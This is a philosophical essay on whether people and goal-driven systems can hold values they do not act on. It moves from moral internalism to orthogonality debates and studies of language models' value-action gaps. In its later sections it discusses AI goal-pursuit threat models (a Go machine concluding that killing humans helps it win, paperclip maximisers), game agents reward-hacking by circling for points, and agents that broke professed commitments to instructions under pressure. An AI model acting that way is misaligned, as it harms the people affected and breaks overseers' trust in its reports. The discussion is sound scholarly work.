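Robertson finds several faults in this. A reason to do one thing isn't usually a further reason against doing something else. If Ann's greater need gives me a reason to help her, it doesn't also give me a reason not to help Bob. Loafing also involves a little power, so there should be a reason in favour of each hour of it. Robertson thinks the two sides come out equal if we count all these reasons fairly. Counting also assumes that every reason weighs the same, which is hard to believe when one person is in desperate trouble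 and another has only misplaced his keys.

The theory also has odd implications. Giving up cigarettes after forty years is very hard, so even the Mara who doesn't care about her health would seem to have some reason to do it. But this reason would be just as strong if cigarettes were harmless and equally hard to give up. She might even have a stronger reason to keep smoking, if doing so against the wishes of her doctor, her landlord and strangers were a greater challenge.

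Robertson's example is a serial killer called Fred, who wholeheartedly values killing and has to overcome great difficulties to do it well. Katsafanas doesn't want to condone murder, and thinks other people can condemn someone like Fred because his acts conflict with what they value. But if Fred's approval of his own life is stable, it seems he could have more reason to go on killing than to stop. Williams would also have to accept that some cruel people have no reason to change, but he would not have to say that the difficulty of being cruel counts in its favour.

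Robertson's most basic objection is to the assumption that aims give us reasons, which he thinks relies on an ambiguity in the idea of success. If action aims at overcoming resistance, someone who overcomes resistance has succeeded in acting, but it doesn't follow that he has acted well in any sense that gives him a reason. Fred may be a good serial killer, in that he is effective, even if nothing about what he does is good. Katsafanas treats the move from aims to standards of success as a starting point that he doesn't have to prove. He can fairly point out that many philosophers accept that an aim gives a person some reason to pursue it, but Quinn's example of the man who turns on radios is a reason to doubt this.

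Silk raises a further problem, which is that even if every step of Katsafanas's argument worked, it would show only that anyone who acts is committed to valuing power. It wouldn't follow that power is valuable, or that its value depends on our wills. A subjectivist can answer that for something to be valuable for an agent just is for the agent to be committed to valuing it. Katsafanas's conclusion would then be enough for the internalist's reading of "valuable for an agent". But people can be committed to things by mistakes they can't help making. If all agents were built so that they had to overrate power, they would still be committed to valuing it.

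## Whether a person can hold a value and not act on it

A person can be committed to a value and still do nothing about it. Suppose Ruth thinks she ought to visit her brother in hospital on Sunday afternoon, but she doesn't go. This could happen in at least four ways:

- Her daughter has a fever. Ruth wants to see her brother, but thinks it matters more to stay with the child.
- She thinks that on balance she should go, and part of her wants to. But it is raining and there is a film on, so she stays on the sofa and feels bad about it.
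- She is severely depressed. She still thinks she ought to go, but the thought doesn't move her at all.
- She is cheerful and has the afternoon free. She agrees that she ought to visit her brother, and has always agreed with that sort of thing, but it has never given her the slightest wish to do it.

Judgement internalists can accept the Ruth with the sick daughter and the weak-willed Ruth on the sofa, because both have some motivation to do what they judge good. The depressed Ruth is a counterexample to the simplest version of the view, but not to versions that make an exception for illness. The main dispute is over the cheerful Ruth. Judgement internalists usually say that she doesn't really think she ought to go, even if she says she does.

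### What it takes to value something

Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, attributes to a 1992 paper by Michael Smith the view that valuing something is just judging it to be good. If it is right, all four Ruths value visiting, as long as they are sincere. Zhang's counterexample is a music lover who takes a course on music history, goes to several death metal concerts and concludes that death metal is good. But it gives her headaches, so she decides never to go again. It would be odd to say that she values death metal, and just as odd to say that the cheerful Ruth values visiting her brother.

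David Lewis thought that to value something is to desire to desire it. In a 1989 paper, reprinted as *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009), he proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He distinguished valuing from merely desiring because an addict may desire his drug and hate himself for desiring it. The addict wants the drug but doesn't want to want it, and he may wish that he wanted an ordinary sober life.

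On this account, the depressed Ruth still values visiting if she wishes she wanted to go, as many depressed people do, but the cheerful Ruth doesn't value it unless she also wishes she cared. Harry Frankfurt's example of a doctor who treats addicts raises a difficulty. The doctor thinks he would understand his patients better if he felt their craving, so he wants to desire the drug, although he has no wish to take it. Yet he doesn't value the drug. A defender of Lewis could answer that the doctor wants the craving only as a means, and that valuing requires wanting a desire for its own sake.

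In *Value, Affect, Drive*, Katsafanas interprets Nietzsche's account of valuing in terms of feelings and drives. Richardson had identified people's deepest values with the aims of their drives. Katsafanas objects with the example of an alcoholic whose urge to drink works much like a drive. If the bar is closed, he goes to a party to drink instead. But the alcoholic thinks his drinking is reprehensible, so he hardly seems to value alcohol.

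Katsafanas therefore proposes that a person values something if and only if a drive gives her an affective orientation toward it and she doesn't disapprove of that orientation. He uses "affective orientation" to mean a set of emotionally charged perceptions and thoughts. If Ruth has one toward her brother, she notices the hospital whenever she drives past, and her thoughts keep returning to him. She doesn't have to judge that visiting him is good, as long as she doesn't disapprove of how she feels.

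The three accounts give the following answers to whether Ruth values visiting her brother, assuming that the first two Ruths are content with their wish to go:

| Account | Outweighed | Weak-willed | Depressed | Never cared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging it good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Desiring to desire it (Lewis) | Yes | Yes | If she wishes she wanted to go | Only if she wishes she cared |
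| An emotional orientation she doesn't disapprove of (Katsafanas) | Yes | Yes | Not while the feelings are gone | No |

Katsafanas's answer about the depressed Ruth seems too harsh. Nobody would tell her brother that she had stopped valuing him. But Katsafanas also thinks that drives are constant and can be inactive for a time, so he could treat a lasting tendency to have the feelings as meeting his condition for valuing, even if depression is suppressing them. The depressed Ruth would then still value visiting her brother, and the cheerful Ruth, who has no such tendency, would not.

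Many philosophers combine these ideas and hold that valuing takes a judgement, a motivation and a range of emotions. Zhang adds that these parts have to be connected. In one of Zhang's examples, Peta thinks ice cream sandwiches are delicious and good for her, but she eats one only to win a bet. Similarly, Ruth might think it good to visit her brother, but go every week because she likes the hospital café. So a person can also act as a value requires without holding it.

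### The amoralist

Philosophers call someone like the cheerful Ruth an amoralist. Externalists about judgement think such people are possible, even if they are rare. In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), Michael Stocker described a politician who once worked to relieve suffering all over the world and now cares only about his family and friends. He knows he could still do a lot for other people, but he no longer wants to. It is hard to say that he never understood what "good" means, because he spent years trying to do good.

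Judgement internalists often reply that amoralists use moral words in what R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense. On this view, when Ruth says she ought to visit her brother, she means only that other people call this right. James Dreier supports this reply with the example of a different politician, who says that a life spent serving others is good but promotes self-reliance whenever he can and has no inclination to help anyone. Dreier thinks we wouldn't take this man at his word.

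The reply doesn't obviously work for an amoralist who disagrees with everyone around her. A woman in a town where everyone else thinks eating meat is fine might work out for herself that it is wrong, defend this view in arguments, and go on eating steak without a qualm. She can't be reporting what her neighbours call wrong. An internalist could say that she is reporting what a committed vegetarian would call wrong, but this is less convincing because she reached the conclusion by her own reasoning.

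Smith gives a more general argument for judgement internalism in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). People deliberate about which of their options is desirable in order to choose one. If someone could think "this is desirable, but so what?", it would be unclear how deliberating ever led anyone to act. Adding a separate desire to do whatever is desirable wouldn't help. If that desire also came from deliberation, it would have to come from a further judgement, and we could ask why that judgement moves people when the first one doesn't.

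Smith then considers a challenge based on Philippa Foot's work. Etiquette requires people to answer a third-person letter in the third person. Someone can know this rule and apply it correctly without wanting to follow it, and so recognise the norm without embracing it. Perhaps the cheerful Ruth has the same attitude to morality. Judgement internalists therefore have to show that making a moral judgement means embracing a norm, and the fact that people normally deliberate in order to act doesn't show that.

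### Whether good people want to do what is right

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that externalists about judgement can't properly explain how good people change. Suppose a woman plans to vote for one party because she thinks it is right. The night before the election, a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for the other party. If she is good and strong-willed, she will now want to vote for the other party.

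Smith thinks both sides have to explain why a person's motivation follows her moral judgement so reliably, as when a woman decides that it is right to vote for the other party and then wants to do so. Judgement internalists can say that moral judgements motivate rational people by their nature. Externalists need a separate desire, and Smith thinks it can only be a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. The woman would then want to vote for the other party merely as a way of doing what is right.

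Smith objects that good people care directly about honesty, fairness, and how their friends and children are getting on. Someone who cared about these things only because they were right would have made a fetish of rightness. Smith compares her to a man in Williams's example who can save only one of several people in danger. The man saves his wife, motivated by the thought that she is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife. Williams thought this was "one thought too many".

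Lillehammer answered in 1997 that a bare desire to do right can be what we would hope for. A man who has fallen out of love with his wife may resist an affair because it would be wrong, and a father may report his son for murder for the same reason. Each man's direct concerns would lead him to do the wrong thing. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir added in 1999 that a desire to be moral can lead people to care about something for its own sake. The woman might first take an interest in the other party's policies because she thinks they are right, and then come to care about the people those policies would help.

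David Copp replied in 1997 that the connection may come from the character of good people, since part of being good may be a disposition to want what one judges right. Such a person doesn't have to think of voting as a means to rightness, any more than a curious person has to think of reading as a means to satisfying curiosity. Smith's argument gives him no clear answer to this, because he claims only that motivation reliably follows judgement in people who are good and strong-willed. The cheerful Ruth makes the same judgements as other people but lacks their disposition, and externalists can say that this is what is wrong with her.

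### Exceptions for the irrational and the abnormal

Stocker points out that tiredness, illness or despair can leave people seeing "all the good to be won or saved" without any desire to pursue it. In response, Smith restricts judgement internalism to the claim that someone who judges an act desirable is either motivated to do it or irrational.

Stocker denied that a gap between judgement and motivation shows irrationality, since despair and apathy needn't be irrational. Smith answers that states like despair would not interfere with a perfectly rational person's thinking, whether or not despair itself is irrational. Depression and exhaustion also stop people from drawing ordinary inferences, and we count that as a failure of reasoning. So Ruth can sincerely judge that she ought to go and feel no motivation to, because her depression is blocking the connection that would otherwise hold between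 the two.

Dreier thinks that moral judgements motivate a person if she is psychologically normal. Others think that the connection between moral judgement and motivation holds for communities. On this view, an isolated amoralist can make moral judgements, but only because she learned the words from people who are usually motivated by such judgements.

These restrictions protect judgement internalism from the counterexample of the depressed Ruth, but they could also make it trivial. If "irrational" just meant "not moved by one's moral judgements", everyone could accept Smith's claim. He avoids this by applying his advice model to moral judgements. On this model, judging an act right is roughly judging that one's fully rational self would want one to do it. Someone who believes that and still has no desire to do the act is incoherent by her own standards. But the cheerful Ruth may think that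 visiting her brother is right without having any opinion about what a fully rational Ruth would want. Her indifference would then be incoherent only if Smith's analysis of her judgement is correct.

Dreier's condition has the same problem. The cheerful Ruth works, sleeps well and has friends. If her lack of moral concern is enough to make her abnormal, she can't be a counterexample, whatever moral judgements are like.

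### Patients with brain damage

In "Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?" (2003), Adina Roskies argued that some real people make moral judgments without being motivated by them. Her evidence came from patients who, as adults, had damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the bottom and middle of the frontal lobes. The best-known, EVR, had an operation for a brain tumour at thirty-five. His intelligence and memory remained excellent, but he lost his savings in a foolish business venture and couldn't keep a job. When Saver and Damasio tested him in 1991, he reasoned about moral dilemmas and social problems at least as well as most people.

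Roskies relied on skin conductance to show that such patients lack motivation. Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly because something stirs them. In a 1990 study by Damasio and colleagues, healthy people responded strongly to disturbing pictures, such as photographs of injured bodies, but a few patients with ventromedial damage hardly responded when they only looked at the pictures. Roskies concluded that the patients make ordinary moral judgements without the motivation that judgement internalists say must go with them.

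Michael Cholbi questioned whether the patients really have the beliefs they express. We usually judge what people believe by both what they say and what they do, and here the two conflict. Roskies replied in 2006 that the patients learned moral words before their injuries and still use them correctly, and that nothing suggests they no longer understand them. Her reply seems right, unless we assume from the start that moral beliefs must motivate.

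Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine raised a more serious problem in 2008. The patients mostly answered questions about what someone in a story should do. Judgement internalism is more plausible as a claim about people's judgements of what they ought to do themselves, now, and the patients may fail to make those judgements when the time comes. Kennett and Fine also doubt that a weak skin response shows a lack of motivation. People can be motivated to pay a bill without sweating, and the patients responded much more normally when they had to describe the pictures aloud.

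Later work also suggests that the patients' moral judgements are not entirely normal. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six people with this kind of damage, who were more willing than others to approve of directly harming one person to save several, for instance by smothering a baby whose crying would give away a group in hiding. A conditional internalist can also say that people with brain damage are not psychologically normal. Roskies thinks that a version of internalism weak enough to allow for these patients is no longer interesting.

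### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are the usual real-life candidates for amoralists, because they often say they know what they did was wrong but don't care. In 1995, James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in secure British hospitals. He asked them about moral offences, such as one child hitting another, and breaches of convention, such as a child talking in class. Most people, including young children, think that if the teacher allowed both, hitting would still be wrong but talking would be fine. The psychopaths thought both would still be wrong.

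Some internalists took this as evidence that psychopaths don't understand morality and therefore don't make real moral judgements. But Blair's psychopaths may have called everything wrong because they wanted to seem reformed. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl removed this incentive in a 2012 study of 109 offenders by telling them how many of the acts on a list were morally wrong, so that calling everything wrong would not help. An offender's overall psychopathy score didn't predict how well he identified the wrong acts, although some components of the score did.

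Even a perfect score wouldn't settle the philosophical question, because someone could sort the acts correctly just by knowing what other people think. The studies also didn't measure whether psychopaths who judged an act wrong felt even slight reluctance to do it, and judgement internalism is compatible with a psychopath who feels such reluctance and ignores it.

### What people say about someone who is unmoved

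Philosophers disagree about whether amoralists are possible. In a survey of 102 metaethicists, 45 accepted or leaned towards judgement internalism and 37 towards externalism. Their theories may influence their intuitions, so some researchers have asked people who have no theory to defend.

Shaun Nichols told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopath who kills people for money and says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. 85% said that John really understands that hurting others is wrong. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated the study word for word with 93 people online, and only 48% said so. When they asked 40 American students, 50% did.

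They also thought the design was poor. John might feel faint reluctance, and a wish to blame him might lead people to say that he understands. Judgement internalism is also a claim about what people believe, not what they understand. So they wrote a milder story about Anna, who is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, twenty dollars will go to starving children. She classifies not taking the left one as "morally wrong", yet has no impulse to take it and feels no guilt.

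The researchers varied the explanation for Anna's indifference and asked different groups whether she "understands" or "believes" that her choice is wrong. They also included a version in which she does feel torn, because she prefers the colour of the other phone. The percentages who said yes were:

| Anna's situation | Understands | Believes |
|---|---|---|
| She feels torn but gives in | 85% | 80% |
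| A personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% |
| She lacks empathy | 76% | 46% |
| The story gives no explanation | 55% | 36% |
| She only follows how others use the words | 51% | 45% |

Björnsson and colleagues think most people assume that moral beliefs come with motivation, but make an exception when something explains why the motivation is missing. This fits conditional internalism. They point out that people were as willing to ascribe a belief to a version of Anna who merely follows how others talk as to a version who lacks empathy. So people who say that an amoralist "believes" an act is wrong may not mean that she has made a moral judgement of her own.

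The pattern is suggestive, but some groups had only about forty people, and not all the differences were statistically significant. For example, the gap in belief between the Anna without empathy and the Anna whose indifference has no explanation could be due to chance. The wording may also have favoured internalism, because the story always puts "morally wrong" in quotation marks and describes Anna as classifying actions, which could make her sound as if she is merely labelling them.

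Strandberg and Björklund's earlier study, *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, found little support for the best-known versions of internalism. They asked whether a woman who is not motivated to give to the starving could still think she is morally required to, and in most of their scenarios a majority of participants said yes. Björnsson and colleagues reply that the scenarios left room for some slight motivation.

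Shields (2016), in *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*, confirmed that people are more willing to say that amoralists understand that an act is wrong than that they believe it is. To rule out the inverted commas explanation, he used cases about abortion and recreational marijuana, in which the characters know there is no moral consensus. The gap remained, although he could use only 77 of his 400 participants because the others didn't think the act was wrong. In another study, 307 people read about Jane, who buys headphones that the till has priced at $15 instead of $150 and says she doesn't care that buying them is wrong. Participants agreed that her friend Sandy, who disapproves, still believes it is wrong while she is asleep. But they tended to deny that Jane believes it is wrong, even though she is awake and has just acknowledged that it is.

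His last study suggests this may be because people associate guilt and regret more with moral belief than with moral understanding. People expected Jane to feel worse about the headphones if they had read that she "believes" it is wrong than if they had read that she "understands" it is wrong, though the effect was small.

Buckwalter and Turri argue in *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* that the dispute between internalists and externalists is verbal. They distinguish "thin" belief, which is just representing something as true, from "thick" belief, which also involves some feeling or motivation. On their view, internalists are right about thick moral belief and externalists about thin. They told participants about Michael, a sandwich-shop worker who has lost all motivation to be honest about his overtime. Only 17% said he believes he ought to tell the truth, but 76% agreed that "at least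 on some level" he thinks so. When the story added that Michael knew of no good moral reason against being honest, the figures were 16% and 55%.

One worry is that almost anyone could be said to think almost anything "on some level". To test this, participants were asked about a politician who had only ever served the rich, and just 6% said that on some level he thinks he ought to help the poor. But Michael used to care about honesty, while this politician never cared about the poor, so the phrase may lead people to look for traces of an old conviction. In the study of Anna without empathy, 46% said that she believes her choice is wrong and 49% that she herself thinks so, which suggests that the words "on some level" matter more than the change from "believes" to "thinks".

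Buckwalter and Turri may be right about how people talk, but philosophers who agree that "believes" has two uses still disagree about what state people are in when they decide what is right. Some think moral judgements are attitudes like desires, and others think they are ordinary beliefs. Surveys can show how people apply the word "believes" to Anna, but they can't show what state of mind she was in at the till.

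### Consequences for reasons internalism

Reasons internalism could be true even if the cheerful Ruth is possible. If no sound deliberative route leads from her motivational set to a visit, Williams would say she is wrong to believe she has a reason to go.

But her case does weaken Williams's argument that Owen Wingrave would have an internal reason to enlist as soon as he believed that family honour gave him a reason to. That conclusion doesn't follow if people can sincerely believe they have a reason and remain unmoved. An externalist about reasons could then describe someone who believes he has a reason but has no internal one. The externalist would still have to show that the belief is true.

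Reasons internalism wouldn't follow even if the cheerful Ruth were impossible. Williams's cruel husband doesn't judge that he has a reason to be kinder to his wife, so judgement internalism doesn't settle whether he has one.

Ruth's depression is a more direct problem for reasons internalists. Her reason to visit her brother surely doesn't disappear when she falls ill. Williams can say that her love for him is still in her motivational set, even though she can't feel it, and that sound deliberation could start from it. If the illness had destroyed her love, and nothing else she cared about gave her a motive to go, he would have to say that she had no reason to visit until she recovered. On the capacity version of internalism, the possibility of recovery might be enough for her to have a reason, because if she will love her brother again in the spring, she is presumably still capable of caring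 about him now.

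## Whether a system built to pursue goals can hold values it does not act on

We can't directly observe how much visiting her brother mattered to Ruth on Sunday, but we can sometimes check how much each consideration counts in a simple computer program, because its makers wrote it down. Suppose a dealer has a program that writes advertisements for second-hand cars, with the goal of selling them. Today's car has been in a crash. Advertisement A leaves this out, and advertisement B mentions it.

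Someone who says that the program holds honesty as a value might mean only that it prints "honesty" when asked what matters in an advertisement. Its makers could get that result by typing the word into the code.

They might instead mean that the program represents honesty accurately. It gives every advertisement an honesty score, and the scores match a careful buyer's judgment. But a program for swindlers would need this ability too, to identify which claims will mislead people.

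Or they might mean that honesty has weight in the program's choices, so that an advertisement's honesty score affects whether the program picks it. A program could do this without being able to produce any text about honesty.

### An outweighed value and a value with no weight

Suppose A scores 10 on the goal and 0 on honesty, while B scores 8 and 5. The program multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and picks the option with the higher total. The goal has a weight of 1, and the table gives the totals when honesty has a weight of 0.3 and of 0. The last row is for a day when buyers have grown suspicious of short advertisements, which lowers A's goal score to 9.

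| Advertisement | Goal | Honesty | Total, honesty at 0.3 | Total, honesty at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 5 | 9.5 | 8 |
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A, suspicious buyers | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With honesty weighted at 0.3, the program normally picks A but switches to B when buyers are suspicious. With honesty weighted at 0, it picks A in both cases. An observer can therefore tell from their choices that one program gives honesty some weight only when buyers are suspicious.

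A program could pick A both times and still give honesty some weight. If the weight were 0.1, B's total would be 8.5, which is still less than 9. B's total is 8 plus five times the weight, so B wins on the suspicious day only if the weight is above 0.2. To detect a smaller weight, we would have to lower A's goal score further. If both advertisements sold cars equally well, a program that gave honesty any positive weight would favour B, while one with a weight of 0 would score them equally.

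Picking B doesn't prove that honesty has weight either. If the dealer had to pay a fine for hiding crashes, A's goal score might fall to 7, and even the zero-weight program would pick B, but only to serve its goal of selling cars. So we can't infer a system's values from its choice unless we know how well each option serves its goal.

The program can also fail for reasons unrelated to its weights. Suppose B has the higher total, but a software fault makes it post A. This failure of execution is the program's closest parallel to the weak-willed Ruth, who thought she should go but stayed on the sofa. The cheerful Ruth is more like the zero-weight program, since she can correctly say what she ought to do, but it makes no difference to her.

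### Whether the zero-weight program has a reason to be honest

On Williams's view, the program has a reason to mention the crash if a sound deliberative route leads there from its motivational set, and not otherwise. If the set contains only the goal of selling cars, the program has no such reason when silence sells better. If honesty has a weight of 0.3, the program plausibly does have a reason to mention the crash, but the prospect of a sale outweighs it. One might doubt that a program that adds up numbers has a motivational set at all, but then an internalist should say that it has no reason to sell cars either.

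The capacity version is harder to apply. In a sense the program could come to give honesty weight, since the dealer could change the 0 to 0.3 in a few seconds. But this is too much like the brain surgery that could give a woman an interest in counting blades of grass. A better test would be whether the program could acquire the weight through its own operation, for example by learning from buyers' complaints, which it can't do if its weights are fixed.

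An externalist can say that the danger to the buyer counts in favour of mentioning the crash, whatever the program's weights are. But externalism doesn't imply that everything that produces behaviour has reasons. An approaching storm gives a sailor a reason to turn back, but it doesn't give the barometer a reason to do anything. An externalist who thinks the program is like the barometer will deny that it has a reason to be honest, even if the weight were 0.3. On this view, the reason belongs to the dealer, who ought to change the program.

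An ethical naturalist would first ask whether honesty is good for the program, and would also need the premise that an agent has reason to do what is good for it. But it isn't clear what could be good for a program.

### What is good for an artifact

When people say that oil is good for an engine, they mean that it helps the engine keep doing what its makers built it to do. The function theory of benefit likewise implies that what is good for the program depends on what its makers built it to do. If they wanted it to sell cars by any means, honesty is good for it only when it helps sell cars. But if they wanted it to sell cars honestly, the zero weight it gives honesty is a defect, as an inability to see in the dark is in an owl.

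But an owl's needs don't depend on what anyone wants from it. If the dealer decided to use the program to train staff to spot misleading advertisements, its function would change, and so would what was good for it, although nothing in the program had changed. The premise that it is good for a thing to be a good specimen of its kind also seems much less plausible here than it did for bees and soldiers. A good match burns up when struck, but it would be odd to say that burning up is good for the match. A maker's purpose seems to show what makes a program good for the people who use it.

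We could appeal instead to the goal the program actually has. Häggström (2021) does something like this in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, where he discusses machines that play Go. For a machine whose only goal is to win Go games, he writes, "negative utility" means "winning fewer Go games". Killing everyone on Earth would therefore have a utility of exactly zero for the machine if it left the number of wins unchanged. On this reading, honesty has no value for the zero-weight program, even if its makers meant it to be honest.

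However, one of Häggström's own examples suggests that serving a thing's goal is not the same as benefiting it. A machine wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip it can find, unless it replaces its goal with preserving ecosystems. If it obeys, the more powerful machine will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Häggström thinks it would obey, because this leads to more paperclips. The heap serves the goal the machine had when it agreed, but the machine no longer wants paperclips afterwards. If Heathwood is right that getting what we want benefits us only if we still want it, the heap does the machine no good.

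Rosati holds that nothing can be good for a thing that can't care about anything, and a number in a sum is very little evidence of caring. If the car program can't care about anything, a naturalist who agrees with Rosati would say that honesty can't benefit it, so it has no reason to be honest for its own benefit.

### Bostrom's thesis about intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that a program more intelligent than the car program need not see that honesty matters. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a machine far more intelligent than any human could have the single final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

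Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He says "almost any" because a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could alter itself and badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also suggests that an agent may only "have" a set of motivations if they are integrated with its decision-making processes. By that standard, honesty is not one of the zero-weight program's motivations, even if its honesty scores are accurate.

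The thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. If Hume was right, a machine that learned every moral truth would still need some desire before it acted on any of them. But Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume, and gives three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves.

A strong enough desire could override motivating beliefs. Suppose that believing it is wrong to hide a crash automatically added 1 to B's total. With honesty at 0, B would have 9, still less than A's 10. A machine might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring such beliefs, or be so unlike us that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

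Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality. Parfit thought that a man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays is irrational, and Bostrom is willing to grant this, because the man could still be excellent at planning. So people who believe in external reasons can accept the orthogonality thesis. They can say that the sand-counting machine has strong reasons to do something else, and that it fails to act on them because it is irrational, not because it lacks intelligence.

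A critic in *The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals would be impossible. The objection is fair if this motivation always overrides the agent's other motives and a highly intelligent agent must grasp the truths. Bostrom can answer that an agent may be good at planning without being able to grasp them. This answer protects the orthogonality thesis but limits it to a fairly narrow kind of intelligence.

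The orthogonality thesis is also only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim and then proceed as if they had shown that hostile machines were likely. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis does not cover how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal.

### Whether a machine that can reflect would change its goal

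In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) think that the usual argument that AI threatens human survival relies on two meanings of "intelligence". In their reconstruction, the argument's premises are that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would be beyond our control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which is Bostrom's thesis. They think that the claim about control concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, whereas Bostrom's thesis is true only of skill in reaching a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow.

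Müller and Cannon's main example is an improved Go program. People who worry about AI imagine it working out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it would do better if it killed all humans. To reach these conclusions, it has to think about more than the board. Human players do this too, as when an adult lets a child win because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think about its power supply could not also conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. They say the line between these two kinds of thinking "seems to be arbitrary."

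Häggström answers that considering a claim is different from concluding that it is true. A more intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely to conclude that it is. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but if "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", it will correctly conclude that killing everyone would not be bad. It can also consider whether it should have a different goal. It needs some standard for comparing goals, and Häggström thinks it would use the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser would consider whether switching to another goal would produce more paperclips, and the answer would nearly always be no.

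Müller and Cannon could reply that this assumes what they deny, since they think the machine might discover a better standard than its present goal. Häggström admits that his reasoning would then be partly circular. He thinks his reasoning would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but he doesn't rule it out.

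Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that even a strong form of judgement internalism would not ensure that a superintelligent machine acts morally. The machine might be better than anyone at answering moral questions and writing papers on ethics, and still not care about doing what is right. The judgement internalist will say that such a machine doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong. But this is a claim about what to call the machine's state of mind, and it doesn't imply that the machine will refrain from doing wrong.

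Dung's reply seems right, unless understanding morality requires being moved by it. In that case, a machine that didn't care about morality would lack some understanding that people have, so it would not be better than us at everything. But it could still be better at planning, which would be enough to make it dangerous.

Dung also thinks that a machine that wants only paperclips has no motive to replace that goal, however well it can reflect on it. This is close to Williams's premise that a rational change of motivation has to start from motivations the agent already has. Korsgaard and McDowell reject that premise as an account of what reason can do, but Bostrom's argument requires only that a powerful machine could work this way, whether or not it would be fully rational.

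Dung finds some support for this in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to do whatever earns it the most reward. Its makers choose what to reward, and can use similar methods to make systems very good at earning almost any reward. Some programs that play video games have learned to go round in circles forever, collecting points, because they were rewarded for points. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to do a wide range of complicated things in the real world whatever it was rewarded for.

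### Comparing what language models state with what they choose

Researchers have begun to compare language models' statements with their choices. Developers train these models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text and then to answer people helpfully. Before a model answers, it gives each possible next word a score, and researchers can study these scores even though the model has no number labelled "honesty". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the gap between the scores of two options to measure how strongly a model prefers one to the other.

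Models' statements about themselves can be almost useless as evidence. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that agents running on three language models, when asked how committed they were to complying with their instructions, expressed strong commitment in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the agents gave the same assurance every time, nobody could have used it to predict which runs would go wrong.

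Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked at a much wider range of values. They took 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, such as loyalty, creativity and social power, and combined them with 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work and religion. They asked each model whether it agreed with a value in a given setting. Separately, they asked it to choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. They varied the wording in eight ways and averaged the answers.

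Each model's statements and choices disagreed in 14% (GPT-4o) to 19% (GPT-3.5-turbo) of its 7,392 comparisons. The paper also reports an alignment score, on which GPT-3.5-turbo gets 0.18 out of 1 even though its statements and choices matched about 81% of the time. The score is low because it depends on the cases where models reject a value, which are a minority. In nearly all of its mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. In most of Claude Sonnet 4's mismatches, it accepted a value and then chose the action that did not express it.

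Some of these values may have no weight in the models' choices, but the study can't show this, because it never changes what a model would give up by acting on a value. In one mismatch, a model agreed with loyalty in a religious setting in the United States, but then chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them, which the description contrasts with "unwavering support". Someone who valued loyalty might make the same choice because they also valued honesty. So the mismatch could arise because another value outweighed loyalty, or just because unwavering support is an extreme example of loyalty. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) also criticises the study for naming the value in its prompts and relying on multiple-choice questions.

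In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They wrote 15,000 questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, and each question offered a choice of four actions that expressed four different values. The models also filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. The correlation between their questionnaire answers and their choices was only 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the 47 people whose answers the researchers kept, it was 0.41.

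If a model recommends the kind option over the safe one in any one of these questions, it may still give safety a good deal of weight but give kindness more. Over thousands of questions, though, how often it picks a value should partly reflect that value's weight, and the low correlation suggests that the questionnaire measures that weight poorly. The models also seem to represent the values well. When the researchers named a value and asked four of the models which action fitted it best, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average.

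But the choices may not reveal the models' own values either. All ten models made almost the same choices, and their average choices closely matched people's. Perhaps some options were better advice, such as saving money when someone asks about debt. The choices also had no consequences for the models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticises an earlier study for the same omission, and makes twenty models carry out the tasks they choose.

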